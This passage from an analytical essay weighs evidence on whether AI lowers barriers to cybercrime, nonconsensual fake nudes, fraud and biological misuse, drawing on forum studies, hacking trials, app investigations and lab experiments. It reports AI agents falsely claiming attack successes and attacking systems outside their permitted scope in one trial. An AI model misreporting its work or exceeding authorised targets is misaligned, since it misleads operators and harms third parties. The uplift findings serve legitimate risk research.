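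A separate study of 163 threads on 21 forums is consistent with this. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes conversations from January to July 2025 about adapting ordinary AI services and selling criminal ones. In *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract of what appears to be the same study, which reports that criminals were curious about AI but doubted that it worked well and worried about its effect on their own security. The security worry is reasonable, since Anthropic was able to examine 832 of its users in such detail.

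### Business, trust and tedium

Hughes and colleagues think AI had changed so little because technical skill was not what limited most cybercrime. They compare criminals to people running small technology start-ups, who need customers, reliable suppliers and a way to get paid. Software is only part of the business, and criminals can usually buy or copy it.

The researchers draw on an earlier account by Anderson and colleagues of how a new kind of crime grows. Once conditions are right, offenders have to overcome barriers to entry and find a way to expand. They then face bottlenecks and defenders, and eventually compete for the same victims or resources. Setup work is one of the barriers to entry, so removing it lets more people start, but they may all get stuck at the next stage.

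Cheaper production can leave offenders no richer, although the people who deal with the extra spam are still worse off. AI let website spammers produce pages far more cheaply, but it did the same for their competitors. They were also losing visitors because Google had begun answering questions with its own AI summaries. Spammers responded by making even more pages, each of which earned less. Romance scammers had a similar problem, as potential victims grew wary of automated messages or went to chatbots for company instead.

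Better software also doesn't remove the need to be trusted, which kept newcomers out of the Russian market that Allodi studied. Even buying access to AI was risky on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, and by 2026 they were seeing more sellers offering fake Claude subscriptions. Many newcomers also wanted company and standing among other hackers as much as technical knowledge. A chatbot can explain a tool to them, but members openly scorned people who used chatbots to write their posts.

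Keeping a scheme going also takes tedious work. Someone has to tend fake accounts constantly so that platforms don't close them, look after servers, deal with customers and turn stolen access into money. Much of this work belongs in the running cost c in the profit formula, so it would remain even if setup were free. AI could reduce it too, but by the end of 2025 the researchers could find no market on these forums for agents that did such work.

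This explanation fits the history of rented attacks, which left little setup work for AI to remove. The University of Strathclyde's statement on the study describes most cybercrime as already industrialised and deskilled. Premise 2 is therefore weak for the most common crimes, but stronger for attacks that nobody can sell ready-made, such as finding a way through a particular company's network.

However, this explanation, like Florêncio and Herley's model, applies mainly to people who want money and leaves out those who act from spite. Some of the tedium is also setup work. Someone who runs fake accounts on a bank of phones has to install and tune the system, then repair it whenever a platform changes its rules. If agents become good at this work, they will lower the configuration barrier in a part of crime where coding skill hardly matters.

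Hughes and colleagues also treat the lack of guides and paid services on the forums as evidence that AI isn't giving people large gains, since both appeared for earlier tools. That is a fair inference about chatbots, since people did trade prompts and accounts. It may work less well for agents. A beginner whose agent repairs a broken tool has no reason to ask the forum for help or buy a guide. Successful use of agents could therefore make the forums quieter, and several were already losing members.

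### Comparing the two

The account data and the forum data cover different people. The 832 include only people who used Claude for a cyberattack, got caught and left a detailed record. The forum study covers people who had merely joined a discussion containing one of the search words on an open forum, and many of them were spammers who never broke into anything. It left out invitation-only groups and people who kept quiet.

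The language model selected fewer than 3% of the forum threads as about AI-assisted coding, while two-thirds of the banned accounts involved writing malware. Both results can be right if only a small share of offenders use AI for hacking, and most of those who do use it for familiar methods. Neither dataset shows how many people are in that small share, or whether the number is growing. Guru and colleagues say it is, but they can't establish that from a hand-picked set of accounts.

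Most of the forum discussions are also older, from when people pasted code from a chatbot, whereas four in five of the banned users had an agent. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the new period. They found that large numbers of forum members had begun using Claude for coding in January. Most still used it for ordinary programming, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Some agents had started to take over dull administrative jobs.

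The language model selected most of the new sample. The researchers had warned that such a sample is misleading on its own because it contains far too much discussion of AI coding. Here the bias makes their result somewhat more convincing, because if agents were turning beginners into capable intruders, and those beginners talked about it, the evidence should have turned up in a sample full of coding discussions. But 575 threads is a small sample for judging a fast-changing technology, and better agents have come out since July.

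The sources still disagree about unskilled people. Anthropic says AI can now do the difficult work inside a compromised network for less sophisticated attackers, but Hughes and colleagues kept finding beginners who were stuck. Anthropic's records may include many unskilled people whose agents tried such work and failed, or the beginners who succeeded may not have posted about it.

Prices might help settle the question. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what forum members charge for fake sexual images, since a falling price would be a sign that safeguards had weakened. Researchers could also track the price of paid help for people who can't get a tool to work. If AI is removing the need for that help, it should get cheaper or disappear. In the first half of 2026, many forum members reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs. Those reports fit this explanation,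 but they were mostly about programming in general, and legitimate developers who had lost work elsewhere may have been competing for the same jobs.

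## Experiments that gave novices AI for hacking tasks

Premise 3 is that AI removes much of the setup work. Ban records and forum posts are a poor test of this because they seldom show who failed. In an experiment, researchers can see who failed and compare people who had AI with similar people who didn't. Novices who used 2025 chatbots did only slightly better at hacking tasks, and the gains were statistically uncertain. By spring 2026, an agent could complete such tasks with hardly any human help.

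### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI chatbots and half could not. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of questions covering an attack from start to finish.

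In general, AI did not significantly raise the share of people who completed a whole chain, either among novices or among more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

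Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they were probably slow, and including their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

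Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards help people. This suits estimates of the effect of public chatbots, but an equally capable model without safeguards might have helped more.

### Help with the first steps

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people at every stage.

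This is roughly what a fall in setup cost should look like. In the profit formula, F is the cost of getting started, while the success rate p affects every attempt afterwards. If a novice has a 50% chance of getting past the first of five steps and an 80% chance at each of the other four, the chance of finishing is about 20%. If AI raises only the first step's chance, to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to about 37%. Raising the chance at each of the later steps to 93% instead would have almost the same effect. Only results for individual steps can distinguish these two cases, and RAND's results are closer to the first.

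Frustration is a setup barrier too. Someone who gives up at a blank terminal never reaches the hard part of the attack, so a chatbot that keeps them motivated lowers the barrier even if it teaches them little.

The early gains could have other causes, however. Few people got far along the harder chains, so AI had little opportunity to help with the later questions. Those who got that far with AI would also have included some who would otherwise have stopped at the first question, and who were probably less able than the people who got there unaided. That would make AI look less helpful in the later stages than it was. Basic skills also cover more than setup. A novice who learns from a chatbot what a network port is has made progress, but hasn't installed or repaired anything.

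The trial was also too small to show whether novices gained more than technical people. Suppose there were 40 people in each of four groups (novices and technical people, with and without AI), and AI raised novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%. These numbers are invented apart from the 18-point difference. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The 13-point gap between their gain and technical participants' gain would be even less certain, because chance affects all four groups. If technical participants' completion rate rose from 50% to 55%, the interval for that gap would run from about −17 to 43 points. A trial would need around 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. RAND's result is therefore compatible with AI having either no effect on novices or a large one.

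### Do weaker hackers gain more?

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied novices, the group that earlier attack tools were supposed to empower. They designed eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically try and had experts check that each step was feasible. The 38 novices made 101 attempts, using either code written by mid-2025 language models or only the internet.

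People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which measured the effect in each task and then combined the results, was inconclusive. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would get further than one without it was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the inconclusive result to having only eight tasks. They also found that models seldom refused to help with the tasks, even when the models could recognise the safety concerns in a separate test.

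The average gain is probably real, but it is small and comes from tasks chosen to be feasible for novices. It is weak evidence of how much AI would help novices attack harder targets, such as the servers in Holm and Sommestad's experiment.

Among participants who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, because people who do badly on one set of tasks are often unlucky as well as unskilled, and tend to do better on the next set even without help. One way to check would be to give some of the weak performers a second set of tasks without the code and measure their improvement.

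A contest showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Hack The Box, which sells security training, ran the contest in November 2025, and its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Across all teams, those with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69.

The headline ratio makes the advantage look larger than it was for the typical challenge attempt. The company calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, so a challenge that almost no human team solved counted as much as an easy one. Overall solve rates were 27% with agents and 16% without. The top 5% of the AI teams was also only six teams. Strong teams also have less room to improve. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so AI couldn't have raised its score, while the best AI team solved 32.

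Teams also chose whether to use AI. At another of the company's contests in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. If stronger teams are more likely to use agents, a comparison of teams with and without them will overstate how much AI helped.

RAND's trial, the script-kiddie study and the first contest all suggest that AI helps less skilled people more, as we would expect if it mainly lowers setup barriers. But each has a different weakness, and none is strong evidence on its own.

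### RAND's retest with an agent

After the trial, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and that model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. In the original trial, almost no one solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work.

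The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. A person only had to supervise the agent lightly and deal with programs that stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond both novices and fairly technical people in 2025.

This is the clearest evidence so far for premise 3, at least for practice targets. The agent picks a tool, reads its error messages and works out why it failed, so the user no longer has to. The agent can also write a new script when no suitable tool is available, which goes beyond setup as defined here. Skilled people could already complete challenges of this kind, so the outcome was new only for the novice.

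However, the test does not fully support the title, because no novices took part. The researchers ran the agent themselves, on challenges they already knew. Writing the prompts may have required no expertise, but people who understand a task can recognise when an agent has gone wrong or a stalled program needs restarting.

The challenges were also "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. A novice with an agent therefore knows for certain whether the attack worked. Real intrusions have no such confirmation, and agents have reported successes that didn't happen, as Claude did to the operators of GTG-1002. No one defended the practice targets either. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

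In at least one case, a model saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so some results may look cheaper than a fresh attempt would have been. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be far below the cost of hiring a skilled person for a day.

### Model, harness and human role

RAND's two studies used the same challenges, but the later one used newer models, gave them a harness that let them act instead of only giving advice, and no longer had a person carry out the steps. The comparison can't show which of these changes mattered most, although other studies provide some evidence about each.

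Newer models account for part of the improvement. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two practice attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on industrial equipment. Each generation did better than the one before with the same amount of computing. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million also improved results by up to 59%, and this required no technical skill from the operator.

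A better harness can also make a large difference without any change of model. Anthropic reports that in the *Incalmo* trials, models completed full attacks on nine of the ten practice networks with the purpose-built system and on none without it, although the researchers had built some of the system's tools with those networks in mind.

The best evidence about the human role comes from a 24-hour hacking contest at a university, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 41 contestants a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. They also ran those models as autonomous agents, in four harnesses, on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 points out of 7,700, which would have put it second among the human teams. Its run took about four hours and cost less than $100 in model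 fees.

The chat records help explain why people with the same models often did worse than the agents. Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to understand a command before running it. But the median time between the assistant suggesting a command or code and the participant reporting the result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after reviewing them. Many were simply copying text between the chatbot and the computer, which an agent can do without a person.

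The comparison between people and agents is not quite fair. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, and fewer than half of the contestants joined the study, so the human scores don't all reflect use of this assistant. Comparing the agents with each other is fairer. Agents solved 49% of the challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on average across the four harnesses, compared with 35% with Opus 4.1 and 15% with the older and smaller Haiku 3.5. The best harness scored 4,900 points with Sonnet and 1,100 with Haiku.

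With the stronger models, general-purpose harnesses did much better than ones designed for hacking contests, but weak models gained little from a good harness. The general-purpose harnesses let the agent install new tools when needed and type commands directly, while the specialised ones restricted it to a fixed set of tools. Tang and colleagues name flexible, interactive tools and long-range planning as the two harness features most associated with top results. Installing tools on demand is setup work, so part of the advantage may have come from agents doing their own setup, though the study didn't measure that separately.

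The improvement between RAND's studies therefore probably can't be divided neatly between the model and the interface. The newer model may have helped only a little in a chat window, and Claude Code may have achieved much less with a 2025 model, but together they solved every task. An experiment that tested old and new models, each with both chat and agent interfaces, would measure this combined effect as well as the separate ones.

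### When an experienced person directs the agent

*Beyond Automation*, a trial that Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, suggests that people can still contribute a good deal. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They matched participants into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone then spent eight hours attacking an identical practice network, starting with only an address and a list of permitted targets. Two experts graded the weaknesses each participant demonstrated, and a third helped settle disagreements.

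| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. The model fees were roughly $7.50 per person, about 5% of what each participant received for taking part.

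The trial's participants weren't novices. Only one person in each group was in the lowest category of experience, and even that category required practical work on testing projects. The people who gained a lot from an agent could therefore already do the setup work. Part of their gain presumably came from saving time on familiar chores, but the result doesn't fit the simple view that easier setup mainly helps beginners. The highest score still went to someone without AI, so AI raised typical performance more clearly than the best performance.

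The agent's run without a human partner may be more informative about novices, since it comes close to what someone would get by typing in a goal and waiting. The agent found more weaknesses than most of the participants, but all of them were in the outer part of the network. It spent its time on one web application, while most of the people who got inside used another. One participant, for example, saw the agent stall on the first application and sent it back to the second. However, this was only one run, and an agent that got inside a third of the time would still fail in two runs out of three.

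Some of the useful interventions took no expertise. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. Other interventions relied on knowledge. One participant noticed that an exploit was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate, after which the agent fixed the problem and gained full control of the machine. Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,131 interventions they recorded by purpose, but not by the expertise required, so we can't tell from the results how many a novice could have made.

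The participants with AI also tended to attack in the same way. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two of the three who succeeded without AI got in through a gateway that nobody in the AI group managed to exploit. This bears on Lohn's point that near-identical attempts tend to fail together. If thousands of novices use the same few models, closing their most common route could stop most of them at once, and harm would grow more slowly than the number of novices.

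The agents were also hard to control. With AI, 15 of the 20 participants tested systems outside the permitted list, compared with 2 of 20 without it. A criminal would not care about permission, but a novice's agent could attack systems the novice never meant to target, which would do extra damage and make detection more likely.

### What a novice would still have to do

Installing the agent was the main remaining barrier after RAND's retest. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may still find this daunting, but point out that a chatbot can talk them through it. It is also easier to get help installing a coding agent than setting up an attack tool, because a coding agent is a popular commercial product with an ordinary installation guide and no connection to crime.

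Harnesses made for hacking may take more work to set up. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student who used such a harness on contest challenges for almost a year. The student began with a separate phase of learning the harness and setting it up. Afterwards, the student found that it made hacking easier to start because it gave an overview and a structure to follow. The case shows that a tool meant to remove setup work can need setup itself, but it is otherwise weak evidence, since the student co-wrote the paper and had about six years of engineering experience, though none in hacking.

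Knowing how to ask AI for help also made a difference. In the university contest, 64% of participants who knew little about hacking but had solved several security problems with AI reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with little experience of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. One complete beginner solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things, and said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what questions to ask. People with little or no experience with AI also received 91% of the refusals. The need to know what to ask had replaced part of the configuration barrier. This new barrier is probably lower, and it may fall further with agents, since RAND's researchers needed only simple prompts.

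These studies provide little evidence about people with no technical background. Meta, for example, measured how much its Llama 3 model helped 62 employees with hacking challenges. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the paper on that work, classes half of them as novices, but Meta selected volunteers partly for their familiarity with a Linux terminal, the text window in which people type commands. Most of the contestants in the university study were studying computing. An agent could save the most setup work for someone who has never opened a terminal. Such a person might gain more from an agent than anyone in these experiments, or might never manage to install one.

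## Sexual images, fraud and biology

The distinction between easier setup and new capability applies well to fake sexual images, because phone apps let someone who has never used a terminal make a fake nude of a classmate. It applies only partly to fraud, where AI mostly saves scammers labour, and poorly to biology, where much of the difficulty is physical.

### Fake nudes, from photo editors to apps

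Making a convincing fake nude in a photo editor took skill. The maker had to find a picture of a body in the right pose, attach the face, and match the skin tone and lighting. A beginner could spend an evening on this and still produce an unconvincing image.

The face-swapping software that spread from late 2017 blended faces automatically but required a lot of setup. Users typically needed a powerful graphics card and hundreds of pictures of the victim's face. They had to install the program, sort the pictures, and leave the computer running for hours or days while the software trained on them. If the result flickered, they had to change the settings or find better pictures and start again. In 2019, an app called DeepNude required users only to choose a photograph of a woman and press a button. Its makers withdrew it within days, after demand overwhelmed their servers, but copies kept circulating.

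Similar "nudify" apps are now in the main app stores, although Apple and Google both prohibit them. Researchers at the Tech Transparency Project, a US campaign group, set up four test accounts for a 13-year-old boy and could access 135 such apps (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report on the investigation, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), adds that the accounts could still download 24 of these apps from Apple and 51 from Google with parental controls switched on. Developers had wrongly labelled many of them as suitable for minors. Apple says some developers add the nudify feature only after Apple has reviewed the app.

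### Easier setup or better image generation?

A still image passes the expert test because a skilled photo editor could always make one, and it passes the tool test because one-click software has existed since 2019. Applying the interface test means supposing that every nudify app is removed but the image models behind them stay online. People who know how to install such a model could carry on, but most schoolchildren could not. So for the typical user, most of the change comes from easier setup.

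DeepNude's brief release supports this. Its pictures were crude by today's standards, but people rushed to use it as soon as it removed the work of making them. Many of these users want to humiliate someone or amuse their friends, so they may give up after ten minutes where a criminal business would persist. People with money could already buy fake sexual images from members of the crime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, but a 14-year-old is unlikely to do that. Picture quality also matters less than in fraud, because a fake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake.

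Better image generation has still changed who can become a victim. One parent in Pennsylvania, whose daughter was a victim, told reporters that they had heard of celebrity deepfakes but hadn't realised that software could use anybody's photo or screenshot, according to 商傳媒. Early face-swapping programs worked best on celebrities because hundreds of pictures of them were easy to find. A model that needs only one school photograph works on anyone, and making the older software easier to set up could not have achieved that.

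Video is the clearest exception. Some of the apps can put a person from a photograph into a sexually explicit video. A skilled editor using older tools could hardly have made such a video from a single photograph, so this is close to a capability gain, even though the user only presses a button.

### How common it is

The Tech Transparency Project reports that people have downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times and that the apps have made $3.9 billion. These figures are weak evidence of how many fake nudes people have made. The downloads average about 41 million per app and total more than one for every two people in the world. The researchers found apps by searching for terms such as "AI video generator", so many of the downloads must have come from people who wanted to make something else.

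Evidence on teenagers is also hard to interpret. A Greek news article, Lymperopoulou's *Ολο και περισσότεροι έφηβοι χρησιμοποιούν γενετική ΤΝ για δημιουργία σεξουαλικού περιεχομένου* (2026), reports that more and more teenagers are using generative AI to make sexual content. But sexual content can include written stories and images of invented people. A useful survey would have separate questions about images of real people made without their consent, and would include victims as well as makers, because makers have good reason to lie.

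Counts from online platforms have a different weakness, which is that they can miss newly generated images. Kelley and colleagues explain that platforms find images of child sexual abuse mainly by matching them against digital fingerprints of known images. This worked because a limited number of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so the official figures may rise more slowly than the problem.

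### The European ban

A European Union ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

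Under the ban, providers of AI systems must also have adequate safeguards against such material, for example by detecting abuse, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The ban would therefore affect not only specialised apps but also a general image generator that anyone could easily misuse.

If easy setup is most of what changed, removing the easiest apps and websites should prevent a good deal of harm, because most of their users couldn't replace them. But enforcement has barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites a day after the ban began. During the American investigation, Apple removed 25 apps from its store and Google removed 6, but copies already installed on the test phones kept working. In the longer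 run, coding agents could weaken a ban by helping people install image models themselves.

### What AI changes in a scam

Fraud is harder to classify because a scam combines several kinds of work, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Part of the scam | Before language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Hire a fluent speaker or send clumsy machine translations | Fluent messages in major languages, almost free |
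| Scripts | Copy them, buy them or write them | New scripts on request, adapted to each victim |
| Conversations | Pay staff to type | A few people supervise many chats at once |
| Persuasion | Rely on experienced scammers | Possibly as good as experienced scammers, perhaps better |

Language models have reduced the skill fraudsters need for translation and scriptwriting, but the outcome isn't new, since many fraudsters already spoke the victim's language and wrote well. Translation and scriptwriting also aren't quite setup work, because a scammer who asks a model for a message in Danish has no broken tool to fix. Ready-made scam kits had removed much of the technical setup before language models arrived.

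Holding many conversations at once mainly lowers the running cost, c in the profit formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, a worker in a romance scam costs $600 a month and can keep 20 conversations going, or $30 per conversation. If one target in 100 eventually sends $2,000, the average conversation brings in $20, for a loss of $10. Now suppose a model can hold the conversation for $1 but is only half as convincing. The average conversation then brings in $10, for a profit of $9.

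A model can therefore be more profitable than a human scammer even if it persuades a smaller share of targets. A scam using the human worker broke even when 1.5% of targets paid, whereas one using the model breaks even at 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Many people who were not worth a scammer's time become worth approaching.

AI could also make the human worker more persuasive. If it doubled the worker's success rate to 2%, the profit would be $10 a conversation, almost the same as before. But the worker would still hold only 20 conversations a month and defraud one person about every two and a half months. A model that held 10,000 conversations a month at half the original success rate would defraud 50 people in that time, so in this example cheap conversation does far more harm than better persuasion.

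The example leaves out collecting the money. For each successful conversation, a gang needs an account to receive the payment and a way to withdraw it before the bank steps in, and a language model doesn't supply either. If the gang can process only five payments a month, it can't collect from the other 45 victims.

As with reading stolen email, the result of the expert test depends on scale. An experienced scammer could already hold any one of these conversations, but no gang could hire enough people to hold millions of them, so running a million tailored scams at once may be a capability gain.

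### Does AI persuade better than a scammer?

Measuring persuasion answers only part of this question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that AI has become more persuasive. But persuasion experiments usually measure a change of opinion, and participants lose nothing by changing their minds. A scammer has to persuade a stranger to hand over savings, often over several weeks, while relatives and banks may be warning the victim to stop.

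If AI-written scam messages work better than ordinary spam, AI may just have given beginners the writing skills of professionals. The messages would show a new ability to persuade only if they also worked better than those written by experienced scammers with the same information about the victim.

Evidence from crime doesn't yet show such a power. Phishing's share of break-ins in Verizon's data didn't rise even though attackers used AI, and romance scammers were meeting warier victims. That wariness could offset some improvement in the messages, at least until people can no longer tell that a machine wrote them.

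Imitating a particular person's voice is more plausibly a capability gain. A con artist could always pretend to be a grandchild on a bad telephone line, but few could sound like a specific grandchild they had never met. Voice-cloning software can do this with only a recording. Because the underlying scam is old, people could reasonably classify voice cloning as either a new capability or a lower setup barrier.

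Experts at workshops held by Kelley and colleagues thought that generative AI had greatly increased the scale and speed of attacks. They expected attackers to get ahead of existing defences at first and defenders to catch up later using their own AI. This is informed opinion from people who fight such crime, not a count of scams. The researchers invited the participants personally, and four of the paper's five authors work at Google, which sells AI and must also deal with its misuse.

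### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has had a better experiment than the other two fields. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience.

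The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

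Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to show an effect in either direction. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

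The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned it expecting about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result still surprised most of the specialists and expert forecasters who had made predictions, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group whose employee helped lead the trial.

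AI users were more likely to start the tasks, and more of them than non-users reached each step the researchers monitored, except for one of the 22. This resembles RAND's hacking trial, in which chatbots helped novices most at the beginning. Part of the AI users' advantage probably came from something like a lower setup barrier, since the first steps included working out an approach and identifying which materials to request.

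### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

AI's effect looks much larger on tasks done at a computer. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. People with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as feasible if no essential part was missing, and the institute tried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring.

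Raising the odds of success 4.7 times raises the success rate by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 54%, which is still a large gain. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar advantage on eight sets of computer-based tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

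The usual explanation for the gap between writing and doing is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still overwork the dough. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes muscle memory from expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, and from know-how that a team holds collectively. A chatbot may help with such judgment, but it is much less help with muscle memory. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody's hands, as more useful than any single AI model.

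But tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and how, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 produced the right result, so the problem seemed to be a lack of manual skill.

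Many participants had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The others might have succeeded less often even with the right pieces and method, since people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways. But the models had often given bad advice on a purely digital step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger benefit.

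### Why a laboratory is not a configuration problem

Some laboratory work resembles setup, because someone has to choose materials, adapt instructions to the available equipment and work out why an experiment failed. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about such failures. If laboratory work consisted only of these tasks, AI might lower the barrier as quickly as it has in computing.

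An agent on a computer can act on its own advice and correct its own mistakes, as the ransomware agent that Sysdig caught did. In a laboratory, the model depends on a person to do the work and describe what happened, and a novice may miss the detail that matters. Cells also take days to grow. If an attempt takes a week, eight weeks allow eight attempts, and each one uses up materials.

Materials are another barrier that advice can't remove. Anyone can copy a program for free, but laboratory supplies cost money, run out and come from sellers who may check their customers. The trial didn't test this barrier, because Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials or set up the laboratory themselves. Novices outside the trial would face these obstacles as well as the ones that stopped most participants.

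How long the need for hand skills will keep people out is disputed. Jia and colleagues argue that it is a weak defence, because a novice can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it. Learning to judge undocumented failures takes years, but they think the simplest routes to harm don't require that judgment. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, more than the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed all the core tasks in eight weeks, so learning the individual skills is evidently not enough to complete the procedure.

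Trained scientists already have practical laboratory skills and often have access to a laboratory. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) says that all five of the worrying biology cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientists. Five cases that a company chose to publish can't show who poses the greatest risk, but they suggest that the person who gains most from AI in biology may not be a beginner.

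### Where setup help matters most

Lower setup barriers probably add most to harm where the whole task is digital, so that software can do the work and retry after a failure, and where working tools are already public. Making fake nude photographs meets both conditions. Scams are digital until the money has to move, and lower barriers mainly save labour there. In biology, public instructions only describe a method, and somebody still has to make it work by hand.

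A field can move closer to meeting these conditions even if the AI model does not change. If laboratories with robots accepted experiments as computer files from anyone who paid, an agent could submit an experiment, read the results and correct its own mistakes. Much of the work that now requires manual skill would become setup work, and the laboratories' identity checks would be a more important barrier than a novice's lack of skill.

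## Whether new capabilities now account for more of the risk

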